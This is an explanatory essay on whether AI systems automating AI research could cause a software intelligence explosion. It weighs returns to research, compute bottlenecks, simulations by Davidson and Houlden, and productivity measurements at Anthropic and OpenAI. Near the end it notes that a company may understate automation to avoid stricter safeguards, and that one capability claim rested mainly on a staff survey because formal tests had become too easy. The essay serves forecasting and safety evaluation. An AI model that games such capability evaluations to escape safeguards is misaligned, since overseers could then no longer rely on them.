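Whether this makes r too high or too low depends on how fast the missing effort grew. Suppose software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers counted doubles, which gives an r of 1.6. The true r is 2.7 if the whole community whose ideas mattered grew by only 50 per cent a year, and 1.0 if it tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than the companies, so an estimate based on companies alone would be too low. They also note that outside ideas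 may be less useful to the leading companies because they haven't been tested on the largest training runs.

The measure of output is no better. Ho and Whitfill assumed a constant rate of progress, but think it may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Most estimates also cover only pretraining, leaving out gains from post-training and from the tools that developers build around a model. If researchers made more progress than estimated, the true r is higher.

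### Growing compute in the past

The strongest reason to think the estimates are too high is that they come from years when compute was growing very fast. The number of researchers and the amount of compute rose together, so comparing the number of researchers with results attributes some of the effect of compute to the researchers. Chan and colleagues accept that r would therefore be lower on fixed or slowly growing hardware. Algorithms that help mainly on larger machines, such as the transformer, add to the error.

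One comparison suggests how large the error might be. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured only how much compute it took to reach one fixed level of performance, and found a doubling time of 16 months. Since the research effort was the same, using the slower figure reduces r by a little under half, which would lower the computer vision estimate from 1.4 to about 0.8.

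Even OpenAI's method doesn't show how fast software would improve on a fixed stock of machines. It tracks the compute needed to reach a set level of performance, which falls every year, so its estimate is based on smaller and smaller training runs. Researchers who always worked at one scale might have made somewhat faster progress.

### Why the 17-month figure is weaker than r

The λ of 1.40 in the first worked case is the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord notes that λ is normally at most 1 in models of this kind, because people who work at the same time get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic and attribute it partly to a lack of data.

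A steady trend determines r, the ratio of the exponents λ and β, but not each exponent separately. If software quality doubles 1.39 times for each doubling of effort, λ and β could be 1.40 and 1.01, or 0.60 and 0.43. An unrealistic λ therefore doesn't make r wrong. But the 17-month figure depends on the difference between the exponents, which the trend doesn't determine. With the same r and the same first doubling of 4.5 months, the tenfold speed-up would come after 23 months if λ were 1, and after 37 months if λ were 0.6.

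However, the calculation is conservative in one respect. It starts at today's pace, even though full automation could replace a few thousand researchers with millions. If a company went from 2,000 researchers to 20 million and λ really were 1.40, progress would immediately become about 400,000 times as fast, and software quality would double in half a minute, which is too little time to run an experiment.

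The half-minute doubling shows that the equation can't hold for sudden, enormous increases in effort. Economists have tested it mostly on growth of a few per cent a year. It also lacks the limit on parallel work that Trammell's model includes. We can infer little about r from that limit, because r describes what happens as effort accumulates, but the limit makes any timetable derived from the equation doubtful.

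### Efficiency and intelligence

Better software also may not increase the number of researchers proportionally. Research effort rises exactly in proportion to A if A measures how efficiently a company uses compute to run its AI, but the estimates of r are based on how efficiently it uses compute to train one.

Training efficiency and running efficiency can improve at different rates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers a method that gives the same performance with a model half the size. The smaller model takes half as much compute to run. It also needs half as much training data, so training it takes a quarter as much compute. Training efficiency has therefore doubled twice while running efficiency has doubled once. If all progress were of this kind, the computer vision estimate of 1.4 would correspond to an r of 0.7 for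 the number of AI researchers. Other improvements help both kinds of efficiency equally, and some, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, reduce the compute needed to run it without affecting training. Davidson and Houlden estimate that r for running efficiency alone is between 1 and 2.

A developer can also use better training methods to make a more capable model at the same cost. To include this in the equation, a modeller has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, though they call this assumption questionable. They suggest that even a vast number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. If so, improvements in capability are worth more than the assumption implies, and the true r is higher.

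Ho and Whitfill also see an effect in the other direction. If A measured intelligence, it would probably have grown much more slowly than effective compute has, and a smaller output from the same research effort means a lower r. They have almost no data on how much a gain in intelligence adds to research.

This is why Ord calls the result a labour explosion and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He treats the labour model as a lower bound, but the number of researchers could grow more slowly than the model predicts if fixed compute or limits on parallel work make r smaller than estimated.

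### How large an acceleration to expect

Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, tried to correct r for these problems by adjusting the computer vision estimate one step at a time. They then simulated what would follow.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves AI further | 4 |
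| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final value of r is above 1, but it depends heavily on judgement. For the second row, small machine learning experiments suggested multiplying r by 1.7 to account for more capable AI, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 would have given an r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 would have given about 1.5. They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and put the chance that progress at first accelerates at about 60 per cent.

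Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. Research labour then rises 900-fold at once, while compute stays fixed. They expect this to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They draw partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply a speed-up of about 10 when they judged the whole effect and 28 when they judged its parts separately. A simple economic model gave 15. The median is lower than these figures because less capable systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

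The simulation also sets a limit on software, and r falls steadily towards zero as software approaches it. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Progress then begins to slow, although most of the possible improvement is still to come.

Davidson and Houlden place the limit of software progress 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system, largely by comparison with human learning. A brain has around 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of information in thirty years, counting one per second. A language model of that size would be trained on far more data, so a better-taught brain might reach the same ability with much less computation. Davidson and Houlden also add gains from better teaching material and from learning methods that biology can't use. Reaching their limit would require improvements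 much larger than anyone has observed. Epoch AI found that training efficiency for a model at the level of GPT-2 rose about a hundredfold in three years, but reported no example of a much larger gain.

The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen in one year, and an 18 per cent chance that at least ten years of progress will. These figures refer to overall progress at the recent pace, half of which Davidson and Houlden attribute to software, so three years of overall progress in one year means six years of software progress. They point out that three years passed between GPT-2 and ChatGPT, and another three between ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025.

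Much of this forecast comes from the initial jump. If software progress stayed at its new pace afterward, a sixfold jump would be enough to produce three years of overall progress in one year. The last column of the table below gives the chance of a large enough jump under Davidson and Houlden's own assumptions about its size, ignoring any limit to software.

| Overall progress | Time it takes | Forecast from the simulation | Chance if the pace after the jump stayed constant |
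|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year or less | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years | 1 year or less | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 4 months or less | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years | 4 months or less | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year the feedback loop hardly changes the forecast, because the runs in which progress accelerates roughly offset those in which it slows or reaches the limit. The loop matters more over shorter periods. It doubles the chance of three years' progress in four months, and ten years' progress in four months would be impossible without it. Compressing several years' progress into one, which Chan and colleagues would count as an intelligence explosion, therefore requires a large jump in research labour but not an r above 1. That jump depends on how many AI researchers the existing machines can run.

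Davidson and Houlden tested two variations. In one, developers spend some of their software gains on shortening training runs, and the results barely change. In the other, AI takes over research gradually. The chance of three years' progress in one year hardly changes, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32 per cent, probably because this version also assumes a higher r and more room for improvement. They describe the exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and advise readers not to trust the exact numbers.

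Other forecasts differ mainly on how far the process can go. According to Davidson and Houlden, Bostrom found it plausible that AI could pass from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, while Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would improve algorithms more than tenfold. A tenfold improvement is 3.3 doublings. Even in the favourable case, where r is 1.39, these would take about eleven months and leave progress at only roughly two and a half times today's pace.

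## Whether limited computing power would stop software progress

One reason to doubt that software could improve very far on fixed hardware is that researchers need compute to test their ideas. They can seldom tell by thinking alone whether a change to a training method will help, so they train models with and without it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and 10 per cent on the final training runs of released models. A company that gained a million AI researchers without new chips might choose its experiments better, but it could not run many more of them.

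Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, calls limited computing power one of the strongest objections to a software explosion. Once researchers are choosing experiments as well as anyone can, progress on fixed compute slows down rather than staying fast, because ideas get harder to find and each further advance takes more experiments than the last.

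### Substitutes and complements

The strength of the objection depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing compute. Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as gas can replace coal for heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other. For example, a haulage firm with ten lorries gains almost nothing by hiring a thousand drivers, because most of them would have no lorry to drive.

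Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily compute can replace labour. If labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

A standard formula for research effort is (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/σ. The table shows how many times faster research becomes when K and L both start at 1 and only L grows.

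| Elasticity σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and the compute term sets the maximum speed of research. If σ is 0.5, having a hundred times as many researchers makes research slightly less than twice as fast, and another hundredfold increase adds almost nothing.

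Economists have estimated σ for other industries. Forethought quotes an Epoch AI post that uses 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, close to the value in the third row of the table. The estimates Davidson had heard of imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. He gives good reasons not to rely on these estimates for AI. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

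### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They start from the growth equation behind r, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, but make research effort E depend on both compute K and labour L through the formula above, leaving the weights free. Once AI can replace researchers, labour grows with software quality A while compute stays fixed.

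If σ is above 1, compute doesn't affect the condition for an explosion in the long run, and the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight on labour must exceed 1, so if compute has a weight of two thirds and labour one third, r must be above 3. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires a negative β, meaning each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. With a negative β, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

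Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies responded to changing prices. Compute and researchers are substitutes if a company raises its ratio of compute to staff more than proportionally when compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024, and give 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Staff numbers come from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from financial statements where these exist, and otherwise from job postings and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company probably used. To estimate research compute, they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every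 company in every year.

This gives an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so compute and labour look like strong substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs and that raw compute is useful only for running these. The input that matters is then the number of such experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training run. The estimate falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

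The answer reverses because compute became cheaper relative to researchers in one version and more expensive in the other. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and the largest training run grows a thousandfold, a calculation becomes ten times cheaper relative to a researcher, but an experiment the size of the largest run becomes a hundred times more expensive. Meanwhile, the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If they wanted calculations, they were switching to the cheaper input, as buyers do when one input can replace another. If they wanted frontier-sized experiments, they were spending a growing share on an input that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

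Neither estimate is secure. Research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu concede that this could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2024 suggests that research compute was closer to nine times training compute than to a third of it. If the true ratio were constant, using the wrong one would affect only the constant term in the regression, but a ratio that changed over the years would distort both estimates.

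The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu handled the data. It falls to 1.49 if they use only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, though 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. An elasticity just below 1 is not very restrictive, however. With the table's equal weights, 0.89 would put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's pace. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

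### Why better algorithms may not remove the limit

Forethought replies that an AI workforce would make more experiments possible by improving algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability.

In the frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, a more efficient algorithm doesn't increase the number of full-size experiments a company can run. Suppose a company has enough research compute for ten runs the size of its largest. A new algorithm doubles efficiency, so the same compute can now do the work of twenty old runs. But the company's next flagship model will also use the algorithm, so a full-size run will now do the work of two old ones. The company can still test an idea at full size only ten times.

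The cancellation happens only if the company spends the whole gain on a more capable flagship model. It could instead accept a weaker model for a while, and either spend some of the gain on experiments or make its final training run smaller. It could also move chips from its AI researchers to experiments as the researchers need less compute to run. If the AI researchers use as many chips as the experiments do, this can at most double the compute for experiments.

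Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. Training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of these experiments that the world can run has fallen for a decade. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year and total capacity grows 3.3-fold, the number falls by about 27 per cent a year.

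This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks σ is close to zero, but it doesn't settle the matter. Private companies own a growing share of the large chip clusters, so the leading ones may have been able to run at least as many experiments as before. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the measured progress came from using scale-dependent inventions on larger machines. That progress could have continued even if researchers were making fewer discoveries. A similar argument is that the ratio of labour to compute has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of his post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson accepts that this is weaker evidence if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

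### Learning from small experiments

Limited computing power would be much less of an obstacle to software progress if researchers could test ideas on small models and trust the results at full size. They already do this to some extent. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. It adds that small experiments can't show on their own whether their results will hold at larger scale, so researchers have to check with larger runs.

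Results from small models often carry over only roughly to larger ones. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for the best selection of training examples using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tried several of the selections on one with 7 billion. The good selections mostly remained competitive, but their ranking changed. One that trailed the leader by almost six points on the small model finished within 0.2 points of the best on the larger one.

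Better methods can make small training runs more reliable guides to large ones. Data teams usually compare datasets by training small models on them with the same settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that slight changes to those settings can reverse the conclusion, because different data call for different settings. Lowering the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training, largely solved the problem. Across 23 selections of data, the small runs then agreed closely with tuned large runs. Careful thought replaced compute in this case, and AI researchers could presumably find more improvements like it.

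But a single improvement of this kind raises the ceiling only once. Whitfill and Wu's model represents the benefit of extrapolation as a number, x. If experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run are good enough, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand times as many. A higher x makes progress faster at every date, but it doesn't change the condition for an explosion unless x keeps rising. For that to happen, AI researchers would have to learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

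*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some evidence on how much compute useful discoveries have taken. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on a single machine with eight chips. Researchers limited to eight Nvidia H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, could have made about half of the 36 discoveries.

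However, among innovations that took a significant amount of compute, the total compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Frontier training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, so the experiments behind a typical innovation have been shrinking relative to those runs by something like 40 per cent a year. If this reflects what researchers need, experiments have to grow as training runs do, but less than proportionally, which would put the truth between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. But it may only reflect what researchers had available, since people with more chips tend to use them.

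Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later work to confirm that an idea holds at scale. They also give every innovation equal weight, although some matter far more than others. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer is a partial exception. It took little compute to invent, but its advantage grows with scale, so nobody could have measured its full value on eight chips.

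### Better choices and research without experiments

AI systems doing research could also get more from each experiment by designing it better and stopping it as soon as the result is clear. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers using today's chips would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than thirtyfold. He therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

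These are judgements rather than measurements, but a tenfold gain is easy to believe. If researchers now learn nothing useful from nine in ten experiments, perfect selection would let them run ten times as many useful ones with the same compute. Selection could not improve further once no experiments were wasted, and ideas would still keep getting harder to find.

Davidson also suggests that production methods adapt. Economists find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise research in days. His extreme example is AIs doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, so that thinking replaces experiments entirely. This wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because the AIs' thinking also runs on chips and would take far more computation than running the experiment directly.

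His most promising reply is that some research hardly needs experiments. Progress could come from better scaffolds or faster code, and AI researchers would concentrate on whichever approach used the least compute. A quarter of the innovations on Barnett's list took a negligible number of operations. Many of these were more efficient ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so nobody had to train a model to see whether they worked. Such innovations can still require a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, which spreads the memory needed for training over many chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

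Gains from making code use chips more efficiently tend to run out early. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as efficient. After that, progress depends again on new architectures and training methods, which researchers can't evaluate without training models. More efficient code could therefore speed up the start of a software explosion but probably could not sustain one.

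### Measuring the limit directly

The value of σ can't be determined from past spending by a few companies. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue for testing it directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much innovation each achieves. Random allocation matters because companies normally give the most compute to their best teams, which makes it hard to separate the effects of compute and talent. Ho and Whitfill also want to know how often algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of what counts as software progress comes from better data.

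A full test would vary labour as well as compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both, with AI agents in place of human researchers to reduce the cost. An experimenter could assign groups of ten or a thousand agents to small or large compute budgets, then measure how much each group's best method reduces the compute a model needs to reach a set level of performance. If the thousand agents did much better than the ten even on the small budget, labour would be replacing compute. If they did better only on the large budget, the two would be complements.

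The range has to be wide because σ is hard to measure. With the equal weights used in the table, doubling labour alone makes research 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. These differences are too small for any realistic experiment on research to detect, but a hundredfold increase in labour would make research about 2, 10 or 30 times as fast, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper method that has the same problem. They would ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would show which input is scarcer now but would be little help in predicting the effect of a workforce a thousand times as large.

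Using AI agents makes the wide range practical, but the results would apply to agents with today's abilities. Testing the best-performing methods at full scale would also take as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a handful of companies could do it.

### Training time and scarce data

Even a company with enough compute for its experiments has to wait for the final training run, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. If every new generation of AI researchers needs such a run, the wait limits how fast the software loop can go, just as factory delays limit the hardware loop.

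Developers can shorten a training run by using more chips or by making training more efficient. On fixed hardware, they can only improve efficiency. An algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient could cut a 90-day run to nine days, but using the whole gain to save time would produce a model no more capable than one the company could already train. Developers could instead keep improving an existing model through post-training, which avoids starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

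Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to produce useful examples for systems more capable than themselves. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. AI research suits this method fairly well, because agents can test a change and see whether training improves. Feedback is slower and more expensive in biology and other fields where it comes from the physical world.

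Reinforcement learning can make up for a shortage of data, but it takes more compute, because a model must generate many attempts and, in AI research, run an experiment to judge each one. Researchers disagree about how serious the data shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They also cite earlier work by Ho and colleagues, which implies that data will not become a bottleneck because better algorithms let models learn more from the same data. Better filtering of internet text is probably a one-off gain, whereas AI systems could help design new problems for models to practise on.

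### How much hardware growth the software argument needs

A short burst of progress is possible even if research speed has a ceiling. Suppose that software quality now doubles every 4.5 months, and that each doubling makes the next take twice as long for the same research effort. If σ is 0.83 and AI labour is practically unlimited, effort jumps to 32 times its present level and stays there. Ignoring training time, the first five doublings then take a little over six months in total, compared with almost two years at today's pace. The sixth takes six and a half months, and each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

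With the manufacturing elasticity of about 0.7, the burst is much smaller. Software makes about eleven months' worth of progress in a little over five months, improving less than sixfold, before the pace falls below today's. This agrees with the Epoch AI post that Forethought quotes, which says that with such an elasticity a software explosion would end before a tenfold improvement.

The explosion Davidson has in mind needs much weaker limits. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, and gives it a 10 to 40 per cent chance after allowing for compute bottlenecks. In the burst with a 32-fold ceiling, software improves only about 60-fold in the first year. Davidson says the difference between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 is small in the early stages, but by the time labour has grown a thousandfold, research is about 10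 times as fast with a σ of 0.83 and 32 times as fast with a σ of 1.

Forecasts that leave out experiments deserve less weight. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute in 49 per cent of its simulations, but states that its model omits the compute needed for experiments and training. Including those needs could only lower the figure.

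The case for a brief software-driven acceleration doesn't depend on further hardware growth, provided that existing machines can run enough capable AI researchers. But an acceleration that continues through many orders of magnitude would need more hardware unless thinking remains a good substitute for experiments throughout. If it doesn't, the pace of software progress will depend on how fast companies can add chips, whether investors pay for them or AI helps to design and build them.

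## What measurements at AI companies show so far

The argument for an intelligence explosion can also start from evidence inside AI companies. If the software loop is already running, the companies should be able to see it in their own records. People who argue this way have to measure how much more research a company gets done when its models improve, but they don't have to extrapolate chip prices or defend Chalmers's proportionality thesis.

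### The 15 per cent threshold

According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself if the product of three factors is above 1: the return to research (r), the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable, and the rise in capability when algorithms become more efficient.

They set the return to research at 1, so doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in training compute, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The loop therefore accelerates if a gain of 4.5 points more than doubles research effort. The threshold is about 15 per cent more effort per point, or nearly 17 per cent if the gains compound. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

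Nobody has measured this effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released the older model in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster, and in one influential trial it slowed them down. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, below the threshold rate, which would have produced a nearly twelvefold gain.

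Both figures could easily be wrong. The fourfold gain comes from staff who were using Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from a different model. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, which is very uncertain. The table uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort has tripled every year, and it compounds the gains.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point | Total rise needed over 16 points |
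|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.63 | 28% | 49× |
| 3× | 1.0 | 17% | 12× |
| 3.5× | 1.14 | 14% | 9× |
| 10× | 2.1 | 8% | 3.2× |

If efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a fourfold rise in research effort would already be enough. But research also needs compute, so a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort less than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, quadrupling it raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent per point, which is too low for every row of the table.

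But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the first eight points raised researchers' productivity to 1.5 times its starting level and the next eight raised it to 4 times, the later gains would be worth 13 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is indeed growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier version of their work as evidence that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

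Spending offers another way to estimate the effect. Older research suggests that one more index point is as useful as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of a model. How much this adds to research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Even if the figure is 35 per cent more copies, that share would have to be just over half to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and if it is 16 per cent, the whole budget would not be quite enough.

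No company publishes the share of its research compute that it uses to run coding agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its share had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, because otherwise it would now exceed 100 per cent, and it may still be small.

### What the companies count

Most of the available data come from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. A typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

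The fourfold figure is the median answer from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. Technical workers in a separate METR survey, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold.

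Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude "leads", meaning work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This measure is more relevant to the argument than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent running time for every day of human work. That is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person, but this doesn't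 measure how much the agents achieved. The median user in the organisation was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

OpenAI gives some evidence that the agents remove obstacles for researchers. Researchers now post fewer requests for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting experiments because attendance fell. But the agents still need a lot of help. Between January and July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

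The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate these figures. Rapid automation impresses investors and customers, but a finding that AI can do researchers' jobs may oblige a company to adopt stricter safeguards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Anthropic used this claim to argue that the risk was very low. Most of the company's formal tests had become too easy for the model, so the claim relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

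### Why more code need not mean faster progress

When AI makes code easy to produce, people ask for code they would not otherwise have bothered to write. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts the fourfold productivity figure. It had already argued in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, since much of the extra code would have very little value.

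Faster coding also shifts the bottleneck to the next step that people do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. The company now has Claude check every proposed change, and it found that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Reviewers may therefore catch up, but then choosing experiments or waiting for their results would slow research.

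Compute is one such constraint, and OpenAI's data suggest that it matters now. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing capacity had also grown considerably, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone. In the same month, new security rules restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model. Within a week, the number of chips allocated to that class of model for reinforcement learning fell by 59 per cent. Other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

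In a passage quoted by Redwood Research, Anthropic estimates that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observes among its staff. With an observed gain of fourfold, that would be about fortyfold. Redwood Research thinks a fivefold gain would be enough, if it means that researchers do the same work five times faster. It attributes an estimate of about eightfold to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

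These estimates imply very different speeds of AI progress today. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures figure and 1.8 times on Redwood Research's. All three imply that Anthropic has not doubled its pace. Because the estimates differ this much, a productivity survey is weak evidence about the speed of progress, even if every answer is accurate.

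### How well AI does research

Tests of particular research skills avoid some of these problems. Anthropic measures how much each new model can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. The goal and scoring method are fixed in advance, so the test covers only research in which someone already knows what to improve.

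Anthropic gave its agents more freedom in a project on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, letting them design every experiment themselves. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

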